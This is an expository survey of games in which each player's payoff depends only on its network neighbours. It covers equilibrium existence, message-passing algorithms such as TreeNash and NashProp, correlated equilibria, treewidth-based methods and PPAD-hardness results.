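# Games in which each agent's payoff depends only on its neighbours

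## What it means for a game to be local

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Many of its standard models let every participant affect every other, but in real settings participants often interact directly with only a few others. For example, a salesperson competes mostly with colleagues in the next region, a computer shares work with the machines wired to it, and a junior employee deals with one supervisor. Economists and computer scientists model such settings as games on a network, in which a link marks direct influence and participants further away matter only through intermediaries. They study how this limited contact affects the outcome, starting with whether the game has an equilibrium.

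### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

A game consists of players, a set of actions for each player, and payoffs, which are numbers that depend on everyone's actions. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow road can each keep left or keep right, and each gets a payoff of 1 if both choose the same side and 0 if they collide. A best response is an action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. If one driver keeps left, the other's best response is to keep left too. In a Nash equilibrium every player plays a best response, so nobody gains by changing alone. Both drivers keeping left is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both keeping right. These equilibria are pure, meaning that nobody randomises.

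The standard example of a game with no pure equilibrium is matching pennies. Two players each show a coin. The first wins a dollar from the second if the coins match, and loses a dollar if they differ. Whatever the coins show, the loser would have done better by turning its own coin over, so no pair of actions is stable.

The players can still reach an equilibrium by randomising, which is called a mixed equilibrium. Osborne (2004), in *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, shows that the only solution is for both to show heads half the time. Against an opponent who does so, a player wins with probability one half whatever it does, so it has no reason to change its own strategy. If the second player instead showed heads less than half the time, the first player's only best response would be to show tails every time. The second player's best response would then be to show heads every time, which contradicts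 the starting assumption. Osborne points out that the same equilibrium can arise without anyone tossing a coin, if half of a large population always shows heads, the other half always shows tails, and chance decides who meets whom.

Mixed equilibria matter because every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise, as Nash (1950) proved in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*. The proof matches each combination of strategies with the set of combinations that are best responses to it. Nash showed that this matching is regular enough for a theorem of Shizuo Kakutani to apply, and the theorem guarantees that some combination is a best response to itself but does not provide a way to find one.

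Exact equilibrium is a demanding standard, so much of the theory uses approximate equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than a small stated amount by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. Kearns (2007), in *Graphical Games*, measures this amount in units of payoff, so if the most that anyone could gain is 0.01, the state is a 0.01-equilibrium. Others, including Berenbrink, Hoefer and Sauerwald in *Distributed Selfish Load Balancing on Networks*, measure it as a fraction. In their game, computing jobs do better on less crowded machines. If a job moves from a machine with 10 jobs to a neighbouring machine with 8, it becomes one of 9, which cuts its load by a tenth. If no job can cut its load by more than a tenth, the state is an equilibrium to within a tenth.

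Another tool used throughout the subject is the potential function, which assigns a number to each state of the whole system. When one player moves, this number changes by exactly as much as that player's own payoff. In the drivers' game, the function that is 1 when the drivers keep to the same side and 0 otherwise is a potential function. Any finite game with a potential function has a pure equilibrium. Endriss (2024) gives a short proof in *Congestion Games*, which takes a state where the potential is highest and shows that no move from it can be profitable, because a profitable move would raise the potential further. Matching pennies has no potential function. If both coins start on heads and whoever is losing turns their coin over, both coins show heads again after four turns. Each turn takes the mover from losing a dollar to winning one, a gain of 2 dollars, so the potential would have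 to rise by 8 over the four turns, but it must have the same value whenever both coins show heads.

### Three meanings of "local"

In the literature, "local" refers to three different restrictions. They look alike because each is drawn as a graph, but the edges mean different things.

In a graphical game, each player is a node in a graph, and an edge between two players means that they affect each other's payoffs. The definition comes from *Graphical Models for Game Theory* (Kearns, Littman and Singh, 2013), a 2001 paper cited here in a later version. Formally, a graphical game is a pair (G, M), where G is an undirected graph with one node for each of the n players and M is a set of n payoff tables. The table for player i lists i's payoff for every combination of actions by i and i's neighbours in G, so i's payoff does not depend on any other player's action.

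A local game can be described with far fewer numbers than a general one. If each of n players has two actions, an ordinary payoff table needs 2ⁿ entries per player, one for every combination of everyone's actions. With 100 players, that is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰ entries for each player. If each player has only three neighbours, each table covers the actions of four players, including the player's own, and needs 2⁴ = 16 entries, so the whole game needs 1,600.

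Any game can be written as a graphical game by drawing a line between every pair of players, but the description is then no smaller than the full payoff table. Nash's theorem still applies, so every graphical game has an equilibrium, possibly a mixed one. Kearns suggests that graphical games suit situations with a few strong influences on each player, whereas older models of congestion suit situations with many weak ones.

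A local-effect game puts places, or more generally actions, at the dots. Leyton-Brown and Tennenholtz, in *Local-Effect Games*, use the example of ice-cream sellers who each choose a spot on a beach and do worse the more sellers stand at the same spot or an adjacent one. If nᵢ is the number of sellers at spot i, a seller there bears the cost

Fᵢᵢ(nᵢ) + the sum of Fⱼᵢ(nⱼ) over the spots j adjacent to i,

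where Fᵢᵢ is the cost of crowding at the spot itself and Fⱼᵢ is the cost that spills over from spot j. Suppose each seller at the same spot (oneself included) costs 2 and each seller at an adjacent spot costs 1. A seller who shares a spot with two others, with two more next door, then bears a cost of 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8.

Whether two sellers affect each other depends on where they choose to stand. Since any two can pick the same spot, a graphical game of the beach would need a line between every pair of sellers, and the tables would be no smaller than without the graph. Leyton-Brown and Tennenholtz believe that independence that depends on the players' choices is more common in real games than the fixed sort. Their other examples include coffee houses on a city grid and pairs of people at a party looking for a quiet room when noise carries from the rooms nearby.

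In load balancing on a network, the dots are machines and the lines restrict where jobs can move. A job's payoff depends only on the load on its own machine, but the job can move only to a machine linked to its present one. This restriction can create equilibria that would not exist without it. Suppose five identical machines in a line have 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 jobs. A job that moves one step down the line joins a machine with one job fewer, but its own arrival brings the load back up, so it gains nothing. The state is therefore an equilibrium. If jobs could move anywhere, one on the fullest machine would move to the emptiest and reduce the load it faces from 5 to 2.

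Five dots in a line could stand for five players, five spots on a beach or five machines. The equilibria would differ in each case, so a theorem about one of these models need not hold for the other two.

### Complements and substitutes

How a player reacts to its neighbours matters as much as who the neighbours are. Actions are strategic complements if more activity by neighbours makes a player want to do more, and strategic substitutes if it makes the player want to do less. In the standard models of competition between firms, prices are complements because a firm does better to raise its price when a rival does, and quantities are substitutes because a firm does better to produce less when a rival produces more.

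*When are complements and substitutes dual?* (Neary, 2026) defines both properties exactly for games with two actions, "low" and "high". Let Dᵢ be player i's gain from choosing high instead of low, given the neighbours' actions. The game has complements if a neighbour's switch from low to high never reduces Dᵢ, for any player i and any actions of the other neighbours. It has substitutes if such a switch never increases Dᵢ.

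*Games on Networks* (Jackson and Zenou, 2012) gives simple examples of complements and substitutes. In the majority game, a player wants to buy a product if more than half of its neighbours buy it, so purchases are complements. In the best-shot game, the use of a book is worth 1 to a player, and buying the book costs between 0 and 1. Because the book is easy to lend, buying is worthwhile only if no neighbour has bought it, so purchases are substitutes.

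With complements and finitely many actions, a pure equilibrium always exists and is easy to find. Every player starts at their highest action, and all then repeatedly switch to their best responses, choosing the highest when several are equally good. Because actions are complements, a player who moves down can only give others a reason to move down too. Actions therefore never rise, and since there are finitely many of them, the process must stop at a point where no player wants to change. This reasoning fails for substitutes, because one player's move down gives its neighbours a reason to move up. Some games with substitutes, including the best-shot game, still have pure equilibria on every network, but others do not.

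### Why local payoffs do not make outcomes local

Even when payoffs depend only on neighbours, an equilibrium cannot in general be found one neighbourhood at a time. If j is a neighbour of both i and k, then i's best response depends on what j does, and j's depends on what k does. The actions of i and k are therefore linked at equilibrium, even if neither player appears in the other's payoff table.

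Three students i, j and k sit in a row, with j in the middle. Each wants to study for one hour, plus half an hour for every hour that a neighbour studies. In the only equilibrium, i and k study for 3 hours and j for 4. If k comes to like the subject more and wants a base of two hours instead of one, then in the new equilibrium k studies for 4.5 hours, j for 5 and i for 3.5. Student i studies half an hour more because of a change in k, whose behaviour does not enter i's payoff.

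In *Games Played on Networks*, Bramoullé and Kranton (2015) derive a general rule for how players affect one another in games of this type, where best responses are linear functions of neighbours' actions. As long as the influence between neighbours is weak enough, one player's effect on another is a sum over all the routes through the network that connect them, with longer routes counting for less. Every route pushes in the same direction when actions are complements, but when they are substitutes, odd-length routes push down and even-length routes push up, so the total can have either sign and may occasionally be zero.

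A connecting path is necessary for influence but does not guarantee it. Suppose student j has only 4 hours free. When k's taste changes, j would like to study more but has no time left, so i stays at 3 hours. Bramoullé and Kranton call this a "dam" effect. Players stuck at a limit can divide a network into parts that no longer respond to one another, even though the links remain.

Distant links can also decide whether a pure equilibrium exists. Neary's proof implies the following example, in which five players sit in a ring. The low action pays 0. The high action pays 1.5, minus 2 if the player before chooses high, and minus 1 if the player after does. The actions are substitutes, and each player does best by choosing the opposite of the player before it. If player 1 chooses high, player 2 must choose low, player 3 high, player 4 low and player 5 high, but then player 1 would do better by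 choosing low. Starting with player 1 choosing low fails in the same way, so there is no pure equilibrium. With four or six players, the same payoffs give a pure equilibrium in which high and low alternate. Players can't tell these rings apart from their own surroundings, because each player has two neighbours and the same payoff table in all of them.

The difference is whether the network is bipartite, meaning that the players divide into two groups with links only between the groups. A network is bipartite exactly when it contains no cycle of odd length. Neary proves that bipartite networks are exactly those on which every two-action game with substitutes has a pure equilibrium. For one half of the proof, Neary swaps the names "high" and "low" for every player in one of the groups, which turns substitutes into complements. A game with complements always has a pure equilibrium, and it remains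 an equilibrium when the names are changed back. On any network with an odd cycle, Neary constructs a game like the ring of five, with the remaining players held at the low action. That game still has an equilibrium by Nash's theorem, but at least one player must randomise.

### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Most of what is known about these models comes from proofs. A proof applies to every game that meets its assumptions, including games far too large to simulate, but real shops or people may not meet those assumptions. In the games that Bramoullé and Kranton analyse, for instance, players choose simultaneously and know the payoffs and the network.

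Simulations are useful for studying games that the theorems don't cover. Leyton-Brown and Tennenholtz simulated players taking turns making best responses in games outside all of their existence theorems, and found that play quickly reached a pure equilibrium. This is good evidence about the games they tried, but weaker evidence about games that differ from them.

In laboratory experiments on how people play these games, researchers choose the network, pay people according to the payoffs, and can change the links while keeping everything else fixed, so they can attribute a difference in behaviour to the links. The sums at stake are usually small, though, which could matter. Osborne notes that many people who choose between imaginary lotteries worth millions violate the assumption, standard in game theory, that players maximise their expected payoff. Experiments with affordable prizes find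 few such violations. Nobody has run the large lotteries for real money, so it is unclear whether violations would be common when the stakes are high.

Market data come from real participants with real stakes, but the researcher has to infer the links and payoffs, and cause and effect are much harder to separate. If neighbouring petrol stations charge similar prices, each may be responding to the other, or both may face the same costs and customers. Even when they respond to each other, the influence runs both ways, so the researcher cannot tell from a simple correlation how much each affects the other. Economists call this the reflection problem. Getting around it usually requires an outside event that changes one participant's position without directly changing its neighbours' costs or customers.

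## Finding equilibria by passing messages between neighbours

Nash's theorem guarantees that a finite game has an equilibrium but does not show how to find one. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden, in *Computing Correlated Equilibria in Multi-Player Games*, argue that finding one matters to economists as well as computer scientists, because an equilibrium that nobody could compute is not a plausible model of behaviour. Trying every combination of actions is impractical in a large game. But when payoffs are local, a player needs to know only what its neighbours will do, so players can narrow down the possibilities by exchanging tables with their neighbours. This works best on a tree, a connected network without cycles, because the parts of the network that meet at a player are connected only through that player.

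### TreeNash on a line of three players

Kearns and colleagues gave an algorithm for trees, called TreeNash, in the paper that defined graphical games. It begins by choosing any player as the root. Every other player then has exactly one neighbour closer to the root, and those with no other neighbours are leaves.

In the first pass, players send tables from the leaves towards the root. Each player V sends one to W, its neighbour in the direction of the root. The table has an entry for every pair of strategies (w, v). The entry is 1 if, when W plays w, the part of the tree behind V has an equilibrium in which V plays v, and 0 if not. For a leaf, the entry is 1 if v is a best response to w. Any other player first receives tables from the neighbours behind it. It enters 1 for (w, v) if it can find a strategy for each of those neighbours that their tables allow alongside v, and if v is a best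 response to those strategies and w together. Kearns and colleagues call such a set of strategies for the neighbours behind V a witness, and V lists the witnesses for each entry.

The root looks for a strategy that is a best response to some combination of neighbours' strategies that their tables allow. It then starts the second pass by telling each neighbour what the root will play and what that neighbour should play. The neighbour looks up a witness for this pair and passes instructions to the players behind it, who do the same until the leaves have their strategies.

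Suppose A, B and C stand in a line, and each does a task only if no neighbour does it. This is the best-shot game with a task in place of a book. Write 1 for doing the task and 0 for not doing it, consider only pure strategies, and let C be the root. A is a leaf, and its table allows A to play 1 if B plays 0, and 0 if B plays 1. B uses this to fill in its own table for C:

| C plays | B plays | A must play (the witness) | Is B's action a best response? | Entry |
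|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes, because A does the task | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Yes, because neither neighbour does it | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes, because A and C both do it | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | No, because C already does it | 0 |

C checks the three rows marked 1. It rejects the first because C would rather do the task when B is idle. The other two give the only pure equilibria. If C plays 1 and tells B to play 0, B's witness is that A plays 1, so the equilibrium is (1, 0, 1). If C plays 0 and tells B to play 1, the equilibrium is (0, 1, 0).

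With three players, checking all eight combinations would have been as quick. But a line of 100 players needs only 99 tables of four entries each, because the size of a table does not depend on the number of players.

Each step uses only a player's own payoffs and its neighbours' tables, so the players could run the algorithm themselves, but they would have to be honest. B, for example, would rather leave the task to A and C, and can ensure this by falsely entering 0 in the second row. Kearns lists as an open problem how to design a version in which players have no reason to cheat.

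### Mixed strategies and the grid

If players may randomise, w and v are probabilities and can take any value from 0 to 1, so a table has infinitely many entries. There can also be infinitely many equilibria to record. Suppose that a player gains 1 if it or a neighbour does the task, and loses 0.25 if it does the task itself. A player who does the task gets 0.75, and one who doesn't has an expected payoff equal to the probability that a neighbour does. If B does the task with probability 0.75, A and C are indifferent. If A and C each do it with probability 0.5, at least one of them does it with probability 0.75, so B is indifferent too. This is a mixed equilibrium, and there is a continuous range of others in which A is more likely to do the task and C less likely, or the reverse.

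Kearns and colleagues get round the problem by restricting probabilities to multiples of a small number τ and accepting approximate best responses. Rounding an exact equilibrium to this grid moves each probability by at most τ/2. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and a player has at most d neighbours, the rounding changes the expected payoff of each of its actions by at most dτ/2. The player's current strategy may lose that much and its best alternative may gain as much, so the rounded state is a dτ-equilibrium. On a tree where nobody has more than three neighbours, τ = 1/30 is therefore small enough to find a 0.1-equilibrium. Each table then has 31 × 31 = 961 entries, regardless of the tree's size.

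If the number of neighbours is bounded, the running time is polynomial in the number of players and in the precision required. The tables also contain an approximate equilibrium close to every exact one, so with some extra bookkeeping the algorithm can find an approximate equilibrium with a high total payoff, or one that is good for the worst-off player.

The method also works for more than two actions, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of actions. *FPTAS for Mixed-Strategy Nash Equilibria in Tree Graphical Games and Their Generalizations* (2016) explains why a limit like this is probably unavoidable. Any two-player game is a tree with two nodes, so an equally fast scheme for trees with any number of actions would work for all two-player games. That would give a fast algorithm for every problem in PPAD, the class of search problems that includes finding a Nash equilibrium.

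### The cost of exact equilibria

An exact version of TreeNash is possible because a computer can store the tables exactly, as lists of rectangles. Kearns and colleagues prove that, with two actions per player, the pairs marked 1 form a finite number of rectangles, some as thin as a line. In the task game, A's table consists of three lines, because A does the task for certain if B's probability is below 0.75, never does it if B's probability is above 0.75, and may do it with any probability at exactly 0.75.

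Trees differ from general games in having such an algorithm. Nash gave an example of a three-player game whose payoffs are all rational but whose only equilibrium uses irrational probabilities, so no method that only adds, subtracts, multiplies and divides the payoffs could find it. The exact version of TreeNash can require too much computation, because the number of rectangles can multiply from one player to the next. The proven limit for n players is 3ⁿ, which for 100 players is about 5 × 10⁴⁷.

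In 2001, Littman, Kearns and Singh announced a faster method in *An Efficient Exact Algorithm for Singly Connected Graphical Games*. Each player would commit to a single strategy for each strategy of the next player, instead of reporting every strategy that might be part of an equilibrium. Only at a few breakpoints could it choose from a range. The numbers of breakpoints in different branches would then add instead of multiplying, and the whole calculation would take polynomial time.

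*Nash Equilibria in Graphical Games on Trees Revisited* (Elkind, Goldberg and Goldberg, 2006) showed that the method's output is not always an equilibrium. It also proved that any two-pass algorithm of this type takes exponential time on some trees, even if each player has few neighbours. Kearns acknowledged the error in his 2007 survey. The error does not affect the approximate algorithm or the slow exact one.

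Elkind and colleagues found an exact algorithm that computes all equilibria on a path in quadratic time. *Computing Good Nash Equilibria in Graphical Games* explains that this is possible because the number of rectangles grows only polynomially along a path. An efficient exact algorithm is unlikely for trees with more actions, since *Path Polymatrix Games are PPAD-hard* (2020) shows that finding an exact equilibrium is PPAD-hard with 20 actions per player. That paper left the case of two actions open.

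### NashProp for networks with cycles

A network with cycles has no direction "towards the root". One remedy, which Kearns and colleagues suggest, is to merge players into groups until the groups form a tree. Each group then acts as one player, whose actions are all the combinations of its members' actions. The amount of computation therefore grows exponentially with the size of the largest group.

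In *Nash Propagation for Loopy Graphical Games*, Ortiz and Kearns leave the network unchanged. In their algorithm, NashProp, every player sends a table to every neighbour in each round, as if that neighbour lay towards the root. All entries start at 1. A player changes an entry to 0 when it can no longer find a witness for that entry among its other neighbours.

Ortiz and Kearns prove that on a grid the tables in this first phase settle in polynomial time, because entries only change from 1 to 0. They also prove that the process never rules out an equilibrium, because in an equilibrium each player's neighbours are playing a witness for that player's strategy.

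The combinations that remain after the first phase may include some that are not equilibria. For example, the ring of five in which each player does best by choosing the opposite of the player before it has no pure equilibrium. Yet the first phase, restricted to pure strategies, leaves both actions open to every player, because each action fits with the opposite action on either side. The contradiction appears only when someone follows the choices all the way round the ring.

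NashProp therefore has a second phase, in which one player fixes its own strategy and those of its neighbours, the neighbours extend the assignment to their neighbours, and so on. If the assignment reaches a player who wants to deviate, the algorithm backtracks and tries another assignment. This search is not guaranteed to be short.

Ortiz and Kearns ran NashProp 3,000 times on networks of 5 to 100 players, including rings, grids and rings with extra links. Their program did not backtrack, yet it failed in only 3% of runs, and in the successful runs both phases usually took less than a dozen rounds. But the standard of success was loose. On the grids and the rings with extra links, players could use only six probabilities (0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on), and a state counted as an equilibrium if nobody could gain more than 0.2, on payoffs that ran from 0 to 1. The experiments are good evidence that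 NashProp finds rough equilibria quickly on these networks, but weaker evidence of how it would do at higher precision.

### Correlated equilibria and local randomness

In a mixed equilibrium, players randomise independently, but they can often do better with a shared signal. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden give the example of two drivers approaching a crossing from different streets. If both stop, each gets 4. If only one goes, that driver gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both go, each gets 0. In the mixed equilibrium, each driver goes with probability one half and gets 2.5 on average. A traffic light that shows green to one driver, chosen with equal probability, and red to the other raises the average to 3, and neither driver gains by disobeying it.

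The traffic light is a correlated equilibrium, which is a joint distribution of recommended actions where each player, seeing only its own recommendation, is willing to follow it. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, so one always exists.

Correlated equilibria can be very complicated, since a joint distribution may need a separate number for every combination of everyone's actions. Kakade, Kearns and colleagues (2003), in *Correlated Equilibria in Graphical Games*, show that such complexity is unnecessary when payoffs are local. Their tool is the Markov network, a way of building a joint distribution out of small pieces. In the version they use, each player i has a function ψᵢ that gives a non-negative number for every combination of actions by i and its neighbours. The probability of a joint action a is

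P(a) = ψ₁(a¹) × ψ₂(a²) × … × ψₙ(aⁿ) / Z,

where aⁱ is the part of a that concerns player i and its neighbours, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Such a description needs only as many numbers as the payoff tables of the game itself.

Kakade and colleagues prove that for every correlated equilibrium of a graphical game there is another that gives every player the same expected payoff and is a Markov network on the same graph. A player's expected payoff, and its incentive to follow its recommended action, depend only on the probabilities of the actions in its own neighbourhood. Any distribution with the same neighbourhood probabilities is therefore also a correlated equilibrium and gives each player the same expected payoff. Among all such distributions, they choose the one with the highest entropy, a measure of randomness. This distribution adds no correlation beyond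 what the neighbourhood probabilities require, and they use calculus to show that it has the product form above.

Shared randomness can therefore be local. If one coin sets the traffic lights at two crossings in different towns, giving each crossing its own coin changes no driver's payoff or incentives. Within a connected network, distant players' actions may still be correlated, but only through the players between them. In a long line of players, for example, once the actions of two adjacent players in the middle are known, learning the actions to their left doesn't help predict the actions to their right.

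The same idea helps to compute correlated equilibria. The usual method is to solve a linear programme, a set of linear conditions on unknown numbers, with one unknown for each joint action. Kakade and colleagues use only the probabilities of joint actions within each neighbourhood as unknowns. They require that no player has a reason to disobey its recommended action, and that the probabilities for overlapping neighbourhoods match on the players they share. On a tree, any solution corresponds to a correlated equilibrium, and solving the programme can also find the one with the highest total payoff in polynomial time.

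If the graph has cycles, the probabilities for each neighbourhood can match wherever neighbourhoods overlap and still not come from any joint distribution. In the ring of five, suppose each player and its two neighbours play high-low-high or low-high-low with equal probability. No player gains by deviating, and overlapping neighbourhoods give the same probabilities for the players they share. But no joint distribution produces these probabilities, because high and low cannot alternate around an odd ring.

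Papadimitriou and Roughgarden found a polynomial-time method that works on every network. They return to the full linear programme, which has an enormous number of unknowns, and take its dual, a companion problem with few unknowns but an enormous number of conditions. The dual has no solution because a correlated equilibrium exists. They search for a solution anyway, using a standard procedure called the ellipsoid algorithm, and call this approach "ellipsoid algorithm against hope". Each time the procedure produces a candidate solution, they compute a way for the players to randomise independently that proves the candidate wrong. After a polynomial number of failures, some weighted mixture of these independent randomisations is a correlated equilibrium. To implement it, a mediator draws one of the randomisations, draws each player's action from it, and tells each player only its own action.

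This method finds a correlated equilibrium, but not necessarily a good one. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden prove that finding the best one is NP-hard, even on bipartite networks where each player has few neighbours. The problem is tractable if the network has low treewidth.

### Pure equilibria and treewidth

Treewidth measures how far a network is from being a tree. To calculate it, one covers the network with overlapping groups of players and arranges the groups in a tree. Any two linked players must appear together in some group, and the groups containing any given player must be connected in the tree. The treewidth is one less than the size of the largest group, in the arrangement that makes that group as small as possible. A ring of five players, numbered in order, has treewidth 2, which the groups {1, 2, 3}, {1, 3, 4} and {1, 4, 5} achieve when placed in a line in that order.

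An algorithm can use such an arrangement to decide whether a game has a pure equilibrium, a question that is NP-complete on general networks. It uses dynamic programming, solving small parts first and storing the results. It works through the groups from the outside in, as TreeNash does with players. For each group it records which actions are compatible with best responses by all the players it has already finished with. Checking whether a player is playing a best response requires the actions of all that player's neighbours, so the algorithm also keeps track of the neighbours of everyone in the group. If players have up to α actions, each payoff depends on at most Δ other players, and the treewidth is tw, the running time grows as α^((Δ+1)·tw).

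In 2015, Thomas and van Leeuwen published an algorithm that appeared to remove Δ from this exponent, and other researchers accepted it as the best available. In July 2026, Lampis and Lu showed in *Pure Nash Equilibria in Graphical Games of Bounded Width Revisited* that the algorithm is wrong. For each player in a group, it stores the player's action and best response to the neighbours it has finished processing, but a best response also depends on neighbours it has not reached yet.

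Lampis and Lu give an example with four players, each with two actions. Players 1 and 4 are indifferent between their actions. If 1 and 4 choose the same action, player 2 wants to match player 3, and 3 wants to differ from 2. If 1 and 4 choose different actions, 2 wants to differ and 3 wants to match. Either way, 2 and 3 are playing matching pennies, so there is no pure equilibrium. The 2015 algorithm finishes processing player 1 before it reaches player 4. At that point any choice by 2 or 3 could still be a best response, depending on player 4's action, so the algorithm records no restriction and wrongly reports an equilibrium.

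A repair is unlikely, because Lampis and Lu prove that an algorithm with the claimed running time would imply that the complexity classes FPT and W[1] are equal, contrary to a standard assumption. They also point out that a second claim in the 2015 paper, that there is a fast algorithm for all games with two actions, is false unless P = NP.

They then improve on the older method, using two other measures of a network, pathwidth and cutwidth. Pathwidth is like treewidth, except that the groups must form a single line. To find the cutwidth, one arranges the players in a line so that as few links as possible cross the busiest gap, then counts those links. A link counts twice if the two players affect each other.

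| Method | Time grows as | With α = 2, Δ = 3 and a width of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Older method, treewidth | α^((Δ+1)·tw) | 2⁴⁰, about 1.1 trillion |
| Lampis and Lu, treewidth | α^(⌊2Δ/3 + 1⌋·tw) | 2³⁰, about 1.1 billion |
| Lampis and Lu, pathwidth | α^(⌊Δ/2 + 1⌋·pw) | 2²⁰, about 1 million |
| Lampis and Lu, cutwidth | α^ctw | 2¹⁰, about 1,000 |

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. The last column compares the formulas, not the methods on a single network, because a network's pathwidth is never lower than its treewidth and is often higher.

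The saving comes from storing fewer neighbours. As the algorithm moves along a line of groups, some of a player's neighbours lie behind it and the others lie ahead. The algorithm needs to track only the smaller set, which has at most Δ/2 members. When the smaller set changes from the neighbours behind to those ahead, the algorithm briefly brings in all the neighbours and checks that the player is content. In a tree of groups, three branches can meet at one point with a third of the neighbours in each, so the algorithm may have to store two thirds of them.

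Lampis and Lu show that the exponent for cutwidth, and for pathwidth when Δ is odd, can be improved only if an unproved assumption called pw-SETH is false. The assumption is that no algorithm can solve logical satisfiability on formulas of pathwidth pw in time (2 − ε)^pw for any ε > 0, which would improve on the standard algorithm's 2^pw. For treewidth, they leave a gap between the two thirds their algorithm achieves and the half their lower bound allows. Few known problems are harder for treewidth than for pathwidth, and they suspect that this may be one of them.

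## Why local games can still be hard to solve

The fast methods described so far either work only on trees and networks of low treewidth, or find a correlated equilibrium instead of a Nash equilibrium. On general networks, finding a Nash equilibrium seems to be hard even if every player has only two actions and three neighbours. Researchers show this by building local games whose equilibria encode the answers to other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

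### PPAD and the End-of-Line problem

The usual evidence that a problem is hard is NP-completeness, which concerns yes-or-no questions such as whether a logical formula can be made true. This does not suit Nash equilibrium, because an equilibrium always exists and the difficulty is in finding it. In 1994 Christos Papadimitriou defined the class PPAD for search problems of this kind, using a model problem called End-of-Line.

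A directed graph has one node for every string of n bits. Each node has at most one arrow in and one arrow out, so the graph consists of separate paths, loops and isolated nodes. The graph is too large to write down, but one small circuit computes the node after any given node, and another computes the node before it. The node 00…0 has an arrow out and none in. The task is to find another node with exactly one arrow.

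Such a node always exists. The path from 00…0 cannot go on forever in a finite graph, and it cannot run back into itself, because some node would then have two incoming arrows. If n = 3 and the path runs from 000 to 110 to 011 and stops, then 011 is a solution. If n = 100, the path can have up to 2¹⁰⁰ nodes, and following one that long at a billion steps a second would take about 40 trillion years. Studying the circuits might reveal a shortcut, but nobody has found one that works for all circuits.

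PPAD contains every search problem that can be translated efficiently into End-of-Line. A problem in PPAD is PPAD-complete if every other problem in the class translates efficiently into it, so a fast algorithm for one PPAD-complete problem would give a fast algorithm for every problem in PPAD. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2009) proved that finding a Nash equilibrium of a graphical game is PPAD-complete.

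### Building a circuit out of players

The translation from End-of-Line to a game first turns the graph into a continuous function from a cube to itself. The function is designed to leave a point unchanged only near the end of a path. A circuit then computes this function, and its outputs feed back into its inputs. The values on the wires are consistent only if the function's output equals its input, which makes that point a solution.

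A circuit with such feedback is a generalised circuit. Its wires carry numbers between 0 and 1, and its gates add, subtract and compare them. In the game, each number becomes the probability that a particular player chooses action 1, and a few extra players enforce each gate.

Addition, for example, needs two players besides the inputs x and y. The output player z gets 1 for matching the action of a helper h, and 0 otherwise. If h chooses action 1, it gets 1 for each of x and y that chooses action 1. If h chooses action 0, it gets 1 if z chooses action 1. Suppose x and y choose action 1 with probabilities 0.2 and 0.3. If z chose action 1 with probability below 0.5, h would strictly prefer action 1, so z would match it by choosing action 1 with probability 1. If z chose action 1 with probability above 0.5, h would choose action 0, so z would choose action 1 with probability 0. Both cases are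 contradictory, so in equilibrium z chooses action 1 with probability exactly 0.5, the sum of 0.2 and 0.3.

Each player's payoff here is the sum of its payoffs from two-player games with at most three others, so the result is a polymatrix game. The translation also adds little to the size of the problem. *On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation* (2026) traces it from an End-of-Line input of length M to a generalised circuit with M gates, up to logarithmic factors, and then to a polymatrix game with two actions per player, degree three and a similar number of players.

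### Pure-Circuit

In an approximate equilibrium, the addition gadget gets its sum slightly wrong, and errors can build up from gate to gate. Daskalakis and his co-authors therefore proved hardness only for tolerances that shrink exponentially as the game grows. Chen, Deng and Teng extended this to tolerances that shrink only polynomially. In 2018 Aviad Rubinstein proved it for a fixed tolerance, but one so small that nobody worked out its value. Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues pointed out in *Pure-Circuit* (2022) that this left open the possibility of a fast algorithm that brings every player within 0.001 of its best payoff, which would be enough for most practical purposes.

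Deligkas and colleagues closed this gap with a circuit whose gates impose only weak constraints. Each node has the value 0, 1 or ⊥, where ⊥ is a "garbage" value that carries no information. Each node is the output of exactly one gate, loops are allowed, and the task is to choose values that satisfy all the gates.

| Gate | Input | Required output |
|---|---|---|
| NOT | 0 or 1 | The opposite value |
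| NOT | ⊥ | Anything |
| AND | Both 1 | 1 |
| AND | At least one 0 | 0 |
| AND | Any other pair | Anything |
| PURIFY (two outputs) | 0 or 1 | Both outputs copy the input |
| PURIFY (two outputs) | ⊥ | At least one output is 0 or 1 |

The garbage value ⊥ guarantees that a solution exists. Without it, three NOT gates in a ring would have no solution, for the same reason that an odd ring of players who each want to differ from the one before has no pure equilibrium. If NOT and AND were the only gates, setting every node to ⊥ would satisfy them all, but the PURIFY gate rules this out. Deligkas and colleagues proved that the problem is PPAD-complete, even if each node has at most two incoming links and three links in total. They also showed that weakening any of the gates makes the problem easy, for instance by letting AND output anything when one input is 0 and the other is ⊥.

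Turning the circuit into a game requires a definition of approximate equilibrium. The one used so far, called plain here, limits only a player's average loss. In a well-supported ε-equilibrium, every action a player plays with positive probability must have an expected payoff within ε of the best. If a player chooses a best action nine-tenths of the time and an action worth 0.5 less the rest of the time, it loses 0.05 on average. A plain 0.05-equilibrium allows this, but a well-supported ε-equilibrium allows it only if ε is at least 0.5.

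*Tight Inapproximability for Graphical Games* (Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues, 2022) represents a NOT gate with a single output player v, who gets 1 for choosing the opposite of the input player u's action and 0 for choosing the same action. A player who always chooses 0 stands for the value 0, one who always chooses 1 stands for 1, and one who mixes stands for ⊥. If u always chooses 0, v gets 0 from action 0 and 1 from action 1, so in a well-supported equilibrium with any tolerance below 1, v must always choose 1, as the gate requires. If u mixes, v may play any strategy, because the gate allows any output. The player for an AND gate works in the same way, with a payoff of 1 for choosing the correct output.

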